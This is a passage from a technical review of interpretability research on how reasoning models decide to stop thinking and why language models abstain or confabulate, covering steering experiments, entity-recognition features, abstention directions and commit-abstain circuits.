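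*CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping without hindsight. A 7-billion-parameter distilled model worked on olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench and was asked for a trial answer after each reasoning step. On 633 of the 675 problems, it gave the same answer four times in a row at some point. Stopping there gave an accuracy of 46.0 percent on those problems, compared with 56.4 percent when the model was allowed to finish. The later reasoning corrected many of the repeated answers, for a net gain of about 66 correct answers.

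This does not contradict the finding that half of the tokens follow the last change of answer. Datta and colleagues counted tokens after the final change, while the pilot for *CALM* stopped at the first sign of agreement, when the answer could still change. Reasoning that leaves an answer unchanged may also have been a check that could have changed it. Whether such checks are wasteful depends on how often they find errors, not on the result of a single check.

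Some of the later reasoning does seem to be surplus, but reflective words can also begin useful work. When Liu and colleagues banned "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" after the four matching answers but let the reasoning continue, the model used about 20 percent fewer tokens from that point and reached a similar final accuracy. In a separate test on MATH-500, they banned five more common openings, including "But" and "So", and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports a larger drop from suppressing the words at which the model's state carried the most information about the correct answer. Many of these words introduce reflection. Suppressing them significantly harmed performance on mathematics, while suppressing the same number of other words had little effect.

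Using a model's activations to decide when to stop its reasoning can preserve accuracy better than stopping when trial answers agree. When Liu and Wang stopped the 32-billion-parameter model after several identical answers in a row, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91 to 55 percent. When they trained a small network to choose the stopping point from the activations, accuracy was 90 percent with 17 percent fewer tokens. Datta and colleagues found that a linear probe could save 500 tokens per question while reducing accuracy by less than 2 percent. The activations therefore contain information about whether the answer will change, but these experiments do not show that the model uses it to decide when to stop.

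### When the token appears but the reasoning continues

Methods that stop reasoning early often insert the end-of-thinking token on the assumption that the model will then answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that the model sometimes keeps reasoning in the space meant for the answer and later writes a second end-of-thinking token. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 23 to 34 percent of cases in QwQ-32B and 16 to 28 percent in a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, depending on how they chose the stopping point. The rate was below 3 percent in the other two models.

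When the 14-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems, a second token never appeared if the model had ended its reasoning by itself. After an inserted token, a second one became more common as the insertion cut off more reasoning, reaching about 40 percent when at least nine tenths was missing. The text before the second token also resembled reasoning. It often contained "Wait", which almost never appeared after the second token, and it tended to be longer when the insertion had removed more.

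Koh and colleagues suspected that later positions attended too little to the inserted end-of-thinking token. They added a constant to each later position's attention score for that token, before the softmax in every attention head. This reduced the number of second end-of-thinking tokens and shortened the answers. Boosting the token that opens the reasoning, or tokens shortly before the inserted one, by the same amount did not have this effect. Attention to the end-of-thinking token therefore helps cause the change from reasoning to answering, at least in the models they tested.

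Forcing the change with the boost lowered accuracy from 92 to 80 percent on the 99 MATH-500 problems where the 14-billion-parameter model had resumed its reasoning, which suggests that some of the resumed reasoning was useful. On the other 401 problems, accuracy rose from 86 to 90 percent, so overall accuracy stayed at about 87 percent.

The result also matters for studies that use forced answers. If a program inserts only the end-of-thinking token, the model may keep reasoning before it answers, which would make the answer seem to have settled earlier than it did. Also inserting the start of an answer, as Datta and colleagues did, gives the model much less opportunity to reason first.

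### Having the answer, being able to stop and stopping

The claim that a model knows when to stop can mean that it has its answer, that it could stop, or that it is about to stop. The evidence shows that a model can have its answer without being about to stop. In Qwen3-1.7B, the stop margin stayed far below zero long after the forced answers had stopped changing. Inserting a sentence that stated the answer then made the model stop in most traces, although it could already produce that answer.

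Even saying that the model "has its answer" may be too strong. A forced answer shows that the model can produce the answer when cued, but the model may finish computing it in response to the cue. Without the cue, the activations might not contain a finished answer.

"Could stop" seems to be a range of the stop margin just below zero, where a small change is enough to end the reasoning, rather than a separate state. The threshold in *ThinkBrake* and steering just after a stated answer both work in that range. Steering failed in Qwen3-1.7B in the middle of the reasoning, when the margin is far below zero. None of these studies found an internal signal, distinct from the scores of the competing tokens, that marks stopping as permissible.

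The experiments with inserted tokens also show that writing the end-of-thinking token is distinct from moving on to the answer, although the two normally occur together. A complete explanation of why a model stopped reasoning would therefore cover how its answer settled, what raised the stop margin above zero, and how later positions used the token. If a model keeps reasoning after its answer has settled, the stop margin is the first thing to examine. The cause may be that the model has not yet stated its answer, or that "wait" still has a higher logit than the end-of-thinking token.

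## Interventions on features that accompany "I don't know"

A reply such as "I don't know" usually ends with a stop token like any other reply, so the stop margin at the last step is little help in explaining why the model abstained. It is more useful to examine the beginning of the reply, where the model could have started an answer. One plausible cause of an abstention is that the model did not recognise the person or thing in the question. Several groups have looked for features that track this recognition, then changed them to see whether the model abstained more or less often.

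### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 2B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the pretrained model complete facts about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

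A sparse autoencoder then split the residual stream at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, the researchers computed a separation score,

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 70 percent of known names and 10 percent of unknown ones would score 0.6. Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown names. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank low. The best features were in the middle layers. The top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

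These features are useful but imperfect detectors. On songs released after the training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53 percent of titles and the known-entity feature for 6 percent. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activations and token probabilities on ordinary web text. This suggests that the features don't just track how surprising a token is, even though unfamiliar names are harder to predict.

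To test whether the features affect behaviour, researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The model then abstained almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction instead made abstentions slightly less common. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to abstain in a chat, so fine-tuning may have reused an existing signal.

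They also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and abstentions became much rarer. This is better evidence than steering that the model relies on the direction. But the change applies at every layer and token, so it also affects any other computation that uses the direction. Both interventions had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce abstentions at all.

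The steering was strong, with a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. In one example, the reply changed unevenly as the strength increased. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400 it abstained, but at 500, which is within the range used in the main test, it called him a professional soccer player. At 700 and above, the replies often began with stray characters.

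### Effects on the heads that fetch facts

When Gemma recalls a fact about a name, early attention heads gather information from the name's tokens into its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the output of two of the later heads favoured words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". Ferrando and colleagues found that the later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it.

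In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in nine of ten comparisons. In Gemma 2 9B, the unknown-entity feature did so in only one of ten, although the second-ranked feature did so in nine.

The unknown-entity feature could therefore make an abstention more likely either by raising the logits of words such as "Unfortunately" or by keeping the model from retrieving a fact, which would lower the logits of possible answers. The second would resemble the planet list that ends because the comma's logit falls. The steering results are consistent with either explanation. Repeating the steering with attention patterns held fixed, and recording both groups of logits, would help distinguish them.

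### A default response that familiar names suppress

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a more detailed account of Claude 3.5 Haiku in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers asked the model to say in one word which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, which apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

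In an attribution graph for the first word of the apology, sports features pushed the model to name a sport, while "can't answer" features pushed it to apologise. The "can't answer" features got some of their input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and the rest from features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. The model's tendency to abstain therefore does not depend on anything specific to Batkin.

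When the question was about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". His name activated features specific to him, which activated features for known entities and known answers. Those features inhibited the "can't answer" features, which were weaker than in the Batkin prompt or off.

A simple formula illustrates the difference. Let $d$ be the input from the chat format, $u$ the input from unfamiliar-name features and $k$ the inhibition from known-entity features. The activation of a "can't answer" feature is then

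$$a = \text{ReLU}(d + u - k).$$

| Name | $d$ | $u$ | $k$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The chat format supplies most of the activation in Batkin's case, but it supplies just as much in Jordan's, so it cannot explain why the model abstained only about Batkin. The difference comes from $u$ and $k$. Both changes can be traced to whether the known-entity features are active, because those features also inhibit the unfamiliar-name features. The model abstained about Batkin because nothing suppressed its default response.

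Comparing Batkin with Jordan reveals this, but the graph for Batkin alone would not show it, because attribution graphs omit inactive features and $k$ is zero for Batkin. A "can't answer" feature also resembles the encoded absences that Hesse and colleagues described in image classifiers.

#### Testing the suppression

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These words suggest uncertainty but are far from the apology the model gave for Batkin.

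However, activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model abstain, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism. There is good evidence that known-entity features can suppress abstention, but it does not show how much of an ordinary abstention depends on them.

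The same mechanism may also explain why a model sometimes answers when it should abstain. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write, but it abstained when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model abstained. Apparently, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default response even though the model lacked the particular fact.

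#### Abstentions with an active cause

A model may also abstain for reasons other than a missing suppression. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked it for the square root of 27. The model wrote "I don't know!" and proposed playing with blocks. Without the instruction to act as a preschool student, it correctly answered $3\sqrt{3}$.

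When the model played a preschooler, features for role-playing as a child increased the activation of "I don't know" features. A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was inactive when the question was about the square root of 25, which the model answered even in the preschooler role, and activating it on that question made the model more likely to abstain. This evidence comes from a single attribution graph, but it shows that the same words can have different causes. It is informative to compare the Batkin prompt with one that uses a familiar name, and the preschooler prompt with the same question asked without the role.

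### A model that answers by default

The default may also differ between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found signs of the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. The model abstained on 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. It never abstained on obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. A recent date seems to trigger abstention in this model more than an unfamiliar subject does.

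A search through a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 features found several that accompanied abstentions but none that accompanied made-up answers. The paper concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and abstains only when an active signal is present. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's states, so the search may have missed a feature that marks made-up answers, but the pattern of abstentions also fits the conclusion.

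The paper suggests that post-training determines whether a model abstains by default. It groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because Llama abstained on 97.5 percent of the recent questions it did not answer correctly. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because an active signal triggered by recent dates would produce the same behaviour.

The experiments on Qwen also show that a reply can begin like an abstention and still give an answer. One experiment used 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed its internal state towards abstention once, just before the first word of the reply. With a push nearly as large as the state itself, 97 percent of the replies began like an abstention, but only 30 percent were abstentions. The others opened with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state led to abstention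 about equally often, so steering had selected the opening and the model had continued from it as usual.

The opposite push turned most abstentions into wrong answers, while nearly all correct answers stayed correct. Preventing an abstention did not give the model facts it lacked. Measuring only the log-odds of an abstention's first token would have missed the replies that recovered and the quality of the answers that replaced the abstentions.

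### Directions from matched questions

Unfamiliar names are only one reason to abstain. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for separate directions for ambiguous questions and missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B. For each reason they compared 64 questions on which the model should abstain with 64 that it could answer. If $\bar{x}^{+}$ and $\bar{x}^{-}$ are the average activations at the last token of the two sets, the abstention direction is

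$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{x}^{+}-\bar{x}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{x}^{+}-\bar{x}^{-}\rVert}.$$

Steering then replaces an activation $x$ with $x+m\hat{r}$, where a positive $m$ should make abstention more likely and a negative $m$ less likely.

The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets, not just the reason to abstain. For example, if the unanswerable questions came from a collection about an invented world and the answerable ones from real web searches, the direction would also include differences in topic and style.

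Itai and colleagues avoided much of this by building each pair from one template, so that whatever the two versions share cancels out in the subtraction. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. For missing knowledge, they asked "Who wrote the novel...?" about *Pride and Prejudice* and about an invented title, *Starlight Reverie*.

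These directions changed abstention more than directions from separately collected questions did at the same strength. The effects were concentrated in the middle layers, and random directions had no systematic effect. But the comparison somewhat favours the templates, because the test questions also came from matched pairs. Itai and colleagues did not test whether the advantage holds for other kinds of question.

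Matching also cannot remove a second difference that always accompanies the one being studied. Every missing-knowledge pair contrasts a real entity with an invented one, so the direction may represent unfamiliar names rather than missing facts. Pairs that ask for an easy and an obscure fact about the same famous person would help distinguish the two, and would cover cases like Karpathy's.

#### Cross-effects between reasons to abstain

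Steering along the direction for one reason to abstain also changed how often the model abstained for other reasons. For example, subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less often on questions about invented entities. At their most effective layers, the ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This overlap is small, but random directions in this model typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. The main experiments moved the state 16 units along one direction, which would also move it about 2.6 units along the other.

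A direction for refusing harmful requests partly overlapped with both. The cross-effects were stronger one way than the other. Overlap cannot explain this difference because cosine similarity is the same in either order, so later layers must respond differently to the different directions.

These cross-effects limit what steering can show about why a model abstains. If adding the ambiguity direction makes a model abstain about an invented novel, the direction may include a general tendency to abstain. In one example, the model answered a vague question about a bill and the Pledge of Allegiance with the year 1940. After steering, its written reasoning described the question as ambiguous, and its reply asked which bill the user meant. Itai and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's recognition of uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that steering made words about ambiguity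 more likely in the reasoning, and those words led to the reply.

How clearly a direction separates two kinds of question is also a poor predictor of how well it steers. Steering with the ambiguity direction worked in the middle layers, even though the activations for ambiguous and clear questions barely separated there.

### Testing features at their natural values

Steering can push a feature to values it never reaches on ordinary prompts, and the model may then respond in ways it normally would not. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) therefore retested Ferrando and colleagues' Gemma features at values that occur naturally.

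A replication of the published steering on 400 new questions about unknown entities raised abstentions from 132 to 316, confirming that the feature can steer the model toward abstaining. The size of the effect depended on the counting method. The original method, which searches replies for set phrases, counted 369 abstentions after steering. The replication's count of 316 excluded replies that still gave an answer.

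On another 400 questions, they changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name and set it to a chosen value:

| Value of the feature | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 148 |
| 15.5, high but within the natural range | 154 |
| 117.8, the value reached by the published steering | 196 |

Only the value far outside the feature's natural range had a clear effect. That effect was still much smaller than the effect of the published steering, probably because the published steering also changed the tokens after the name. It raised the feature by about 113 units, roughly 25 times the average difference between matched questions about known and unknown entities.

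#### Installation, removal and rescue

These results show that raising the feature within its natural range does little on questions about unknown entities. To measure how much of the difference between known and unknown entities a feature accounts for, Che and Li used pairs of questions. In each pair, one question is about a known entity and the other about a matched unknown one. Let $A_{qv}$ be the share of pairs in which the model abstains. The index $q$ gives the question asked and $v$ the question that the feature's value comes from, with 0 for the known entity and 1 for the unknown one. The natural difference in abstention is

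$$\Delta = A_{11}-A_{00}.$$

Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the question about the known entity. It measures how far that value is sufficient to produce abstention:

$$\rho_{\text{install}}=\frac{A_{01}-A_{00}}{\Delta}.$$

Removal copies the known entity's value into the question about the unknown entity, and measures how far abstention depends on the original value:

$$\rho_{\text{remove}}=\frac{A_{11}-A_{10}}{\Delta}.$$

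Rescue starts with a change in an earlier layer that makes the model abstain less about the unknown entity. The researchers leave that change in place but restore the feature to its natural value in a later layer. If $A_U$ is the share of abstentions with the earlier change alone and $A_{U+R}$ the share after restoring the feature, then

$$\rho_{\text{rescue}}=\frac{A_{U+R}-A_U}{A_{11}-A_U}.$$

This is the share of the lost abstentions that restoring the feature brings back.

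A known–unknown direction in Gemma 2 2B illustrates the tests. It is the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities, so it doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder. The model abstained on 45 of 148 questions about known entities and 86 of 148 about unknown ones, a gap of 41. Installing the direction raised abstentions on known entities from 45 to 56, which is 11/41 of the gap, or 0.27. Removing it lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 86 to 61, which is 25/41 of the gap, or 0.61. The earlier change lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 86 to 64, and restoring the direction raised them only to 66, a rescue of 2/22, or 0.09.

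| What Che and Li changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last row shows that the tests can give high scores. It covers features that help a very small model choose between singular and plural verbs, and it uses the average difference between two logits instead of the share of abstentions. Che and Li also tested a direction in Gemma for following an instruction to refuse. Setting it to a natural value raised refusals by 29 percentage points, so natural values can have a large effect in Gemma too.

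The published features did far worse. None of their four results was clearly different from zero, but the estimates are rough because there were only 148 pairs. For installing the unknown-entity feature, the 95 percent interval is −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could still account for about a third of the natural difference. The results are stronger evidence against a dominant role for that single feature at that token than against any role at all.

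Another test of the known-entity feature gave a similar result. Over 500 pairs of questions, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The feature therefore did not carry the information at that token that improved accuracy.

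#### Opposite patterns in Gemma and Llama

The known–unknown directions gave opposite results in the two models. In Llama, installing the direction's value almost reproduced the natural abstention rate, but removing it made little difference. In Gemma, removing it had a large effect and installing it had a modest one.

Two simple rules show how this can happen. If a model abstains when either of two signals is on, turning one on is enough to cause an abstention, but turning it off changes nothing while the other is on. Installation then scores 1 and removal scores 0, much as in Llama. If the model abstains only when both signals are on, the scores are reversed, which is closer to Gemma.

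Under the "either" rule, restoring one signal should easily reverse an earlier change that turned off both, yet Llama's rescue score was only 0.26. The earlier change must also have affected abstention in ways that the direction at the later layer could not repair. Under the "both" rule, restoring one signal should achieve little, which fits Gemma's rescue score of 0.09. Che and Li suggest that later components may also have compensated for the edits, which could make the removal and rescue scores too low.

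These scores apply only to the particular intervention. Che and Li changed a single token, but recognition may spread over several tokens and layers. This may be why removal had so little effect on the unknown-entity feature, while Ferrando and colleagues' weight change, which applied everywhere, greatly reduced abstentions. The scores also depend on the method used to write a value into the model. With the grammar features, a method that matched the requested values more exactly lowered the rescue score from 0.88 to 0.56, because it changed the rest of the residual stream differently. Even a natural value for one feature can create an overall state that no real prompt would produce.

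### What steering alone can support

A steering experiment supports the claim that a particular change, at a particular strength and place, makes a model abstain more or less often. That may be all a developer needs. *Dr. No* (2026) uses abstention features to control whether models answer questions about images. Such a method is useful if it prevents unsupported answers without losing too many correct ones, even if the model does not normally use those features to decide whether to answer.

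Steering can identify a candidate feature, but explaining an ordinary abstention requires further tests. Comparing the steered value with the feature's natural range shows whether the effect could occur in normal use. Installing the natural value can then test whether it is enough to cause abstention, and removal or rescue can test whether the abstention depends on it. The matched questions of Itai and colleagues would suit these tests because each question has a partner from which to copy a value. For Claude, one could copy the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt into the Batkin prompt at their normal strength. If the model then named a sport, the lack of suppression from those features would be a much stronger explanation of its apology.

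A failure would be harder to interpret because recognition might be spread over many features, each with a small effect. Researchers would need to test those features together before rejecting the account. They would also need to examine the components that turn recognition into a reply, as Nguyen and colleagues did for the choice between answering and abstaining.

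## Component and behavioural tests of why models answer when they should decline

A feature for unfamiliar names can explain an abstention only if some part of the network uses it to produce the reply. When that step fails, a model may answer a question even though its activations contain signs that it should decline. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment, and they looked for the attention heads and MLPs that cause it.

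### The margin between answering and abstaining

They measured the choice at the first token of the reply. Their abstention set $A$ contains 17 tokens that often open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I". Every other token belongs to the commitment set. The commit-abstain margin is

$$\Delta = \max_{t\notin A} z_t - \max_{t\in A} z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. If "Yes" has a logit of 12 and "Unfortunately" has 9, with everything else lower, the margin is 3 and the model starts to answer. If the margin is negative, it starts to abstain.

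Under greedy decoding, the sign of the margin shows only which set the first token comes from. To check that the first token predicts the rest, the researchers generated full replies and searched them for phrases that withhold an answer. The two measures agreed 97.6 percent of the time, and most of the exceptions began with an answer and then reversed. The choice of tokens mattered little, even though "I" can also open an answer. Sets of 8 to 36 tokens produced circuits of nearly the same size. However, both measures rely on familiar wordings, so they could miss an abstention worded unusually.

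The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three collections. KUQ contains questions with no established answer, SQuAD 2.0 pairs passages with questions that the passages may not answer, and MuSiQue sometimes leaves out a document the model needs. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable question had the higher margin 81.1 percent of the time on average (an AUROC of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance).

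The models still began to answer 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent for Gemma 3 4B. But they also abstained on 29 percent of the answerable ones, so they had no general bias towards answering. On MuSiQue, Qwen 3.5 9B answered only 3 percent of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 54 percent of the answerable ones. Its margin separated the two kinds of question well (AUROC 0.913), but zero was a poor threshold.

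Because an AUROC describes groups of questions, it doesn't show that the model detected the problem in any particular question it wrongly answered. The margin was positive in those cases, so evidence of detection has to come from elsewhere in the network.

### Gates under opposed pressures

Direct logit attribution splits the margin among the components, but to find out which ones matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate. A gate multiplies a component's output by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They left the model's own weights unchanged and trained only the gates, with a loss that is essentially

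$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}(2y-1)\,\Delta(x) - \lambda\sum_k g_k.$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in a batch, $y$ is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, and a higher $g_k$ opens gate $k$ further. The first term rewards a high margin on answerable questions and a low margin on unanswerable ones. The second pushes every gate towards opening if $\lambda$ is positive and towards closing if it is negative.

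They first trained the gates without pressure, then continued from that point twice, once with pressure to close and once with pressure to open. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate followed the pressure both times. Training all the gates together can reveal components that matter only in combination, which removing components one at a time would miss.

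The commit-abstain circuit consists of the components that kept the same role in at least eight of ten random starts. It contained 2.0 to 11.8 percent of a model's components (median 5.2 percent), and about a quarter of the circuit's components were MLPs. The circuit's contributions alone gave the correct sign of the margin for 88 percent of questions.

### What the gates select

The names of the two roles are misleading. Nguyen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the loss opens or closes a gate based on the difference between a component's average contributions on the two kinds of question, not on whether the component favours answering. In the table below, positive contributions favour answering. The first row is their example, and the others apply the same rule to invented figures.

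| Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | Abstention-promoting |
| 0 | −2 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |
| +2 | 0 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |

The component in the third row pushes towards abstention only when it should, yet the procedure labels it commitment-promoting. A component labelled abstention-promoting pushes less towards abstention on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, at least when its own averages decide the label. A signal that corrects unsupported answers would be expected to do the opposite. It would be more accurate to say that components labelled commitment-promoting help the margin separate the two kinds of question, while those labelled abstention-promoting make them harder to separate.

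The ablation results fit this reading. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. The models also abstained less, switching from abstaining to answering on 31.7 percent of the test questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4 percent. Nguyen and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, but it is expected if the group includes components like the one in the third row.

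Across the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1 percent of questions from abstaining to answering and 7.8 percent from answering to abstaining. Two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, account for the whole difference. In the other eight, an average of 9.2 percent switched to answering and 9.5 percent to abstaining. In four of the ten models, removal caused more switches to abstaining than to answering.

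The amplification results fit the components' names better. When the researchers tripled the output of abstention-promoting components, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but wrong abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Amplifying commitment-promoting components had the opposite effects. So on average the abstention-promoting components push towards abstention, as in the second row of the table, but they seem to do so whether or not the question has an answer.

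The researchers also multiplied component outputs by up to 1,000. Amplifying the components that promote commitment nearly eliminated wrong abstentions, but amplifying those that promote abstention left unsupported answers at about 26 percent, close to the original rate. They conclude that the abstention signals are too weak to guarantee abstention. But an output multiplied by 1,000 overwhelms everything else in the residual stream, including what the model has computed about the question. The margin also counts all but 17 of the vocabulary's tokens as answers, so a model whose internal state was scrambled would usually appear to commit to an answer.

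### Whether abstention comes too late

Nguyen and colleagues describe a pattern in which commitment builds up in the earlier layers and abstention comes too late to overturn it. Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones. In the eight models that had both kinds within the first 60 percent of their layers, those layers contained on average 2.7 times as many commitment-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones. The gap varied between models, and in Gemma 3 4B the average positions of the two groups differed by only 2 percent of the network's depth.

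The lateness of a contribution can't alone explain why the model answers. The residual stream is a sum, and contributions of +3, +2 and −6 give −1 in any order. A late contribution can therefore cancel an early one if it is large enough. Saying that the late contribution was too small only restates that the margin was positive.

Contributions favouring an answer accumulated until about 80 percent of the way through the layers, whether the models wrongly answered or correctly abstained. The margin then fell sharply when the model abstained and kept rising for a while when it answered. This difference in the last fifth of the network still needs explaining, since the early commitment does not account for it.

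Timing could still matter indirectly, because a component can influence only the layers after it. To test this, one could take a late component's output on a question the model wrongly answered and add it to the residual stream several layers earlier at the same strength. If the model then abstained, the component's late position would be a cause of the original failure to abstain.

In one of the two published case studies, most of the explanation lies outside the circuit. Ministral 3B read a passage about a Scottish election that says many of Labour's key figures were not returned to parliament, and was asked, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, which favours abstaining, but the total margin was +1.37, which favours answering, so the rest of the model must have contributed about +6.6. The model replied that Labour's key figures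 did not return. This counts as an unsupported answer, although it corrects the false assumption in the question.

### A classifier trained on the circuit

To see whether the circuit carries information that the reply does not use, the researchers trained a small network to predict whether a question is answerable, using the contributions of the circuit's components as input. A policy of abstaining when this network predicted "unanswerable" was correct 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the sign of the margin. Wrong abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The same kind of network trained on random components outside the circuit was right only about 69 percent of the time. On two collections not used in training, the policy beat the sign of the margin for every model tested, by 6.9 points on average.

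Part of the improvement may come from a better threshold, since the researchers calibrated the policy's threshold but left the margin's threshold at zero. For a model like Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue, moving the threshold alone should avoid many wrong abstentions. Comparing the policy with a calibrated margin would show how much the individual components add.

The policy also learned from labels that the model never receives. It was most accurate on KUQ, at 92.3 percent, compared with 74.5 percent on SQuAD 2.0 and 77.4 percent on MuSiQue. KUQ's open research questions probably differ from ordinary ones in topic and wording, so a classifier can tell them apart without detecting that an answer is missing. Like any probe, the policy shows that the two kinds of question can be distinguished from the model's activations, but not that the model represents one kind as unanswerable.

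### Offering an "Unknown" option

Small changes to a prompt can also strongly affect whether a model abstains. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic problems in which the given facts made a conclusion either true or false. When the prompt also included "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the problems, and their accuracy fell from 79.4 to 59.5 percent. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to ordinary multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only about one point.

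The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose it nearly as often, and one explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstention, whatever the word means. But when they added the option, they also changed the instruction from asking whether the conclusion was true or false to asking whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". They used this wording even when the third option was "Cerulean", so the models could work out what the odd word was for. The multiple-choice prompts contained no such instruction, which may be why the extra option had so little effect there. Adding only the odd word and keeping the original true-or-false instruction would separate the two explanations.

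To find out whether the models could have answered, the researchers took the problems on which they had abstained and asked again without the "Unknown" option. The models were right 66.1 percent of the time. Since guessing would give 50 percent, this does not mean that they knew two thirds of the answers. If they knew a share $\alpha$ and guessed the rest, then

$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 0.661,$$

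so $\alpha$ is about 0.32. Even this may be too high for the first attempt. The follow-up told the models to pay more attention and that the problem "can be reasoned out", which rules out the very possibility they had chosen.

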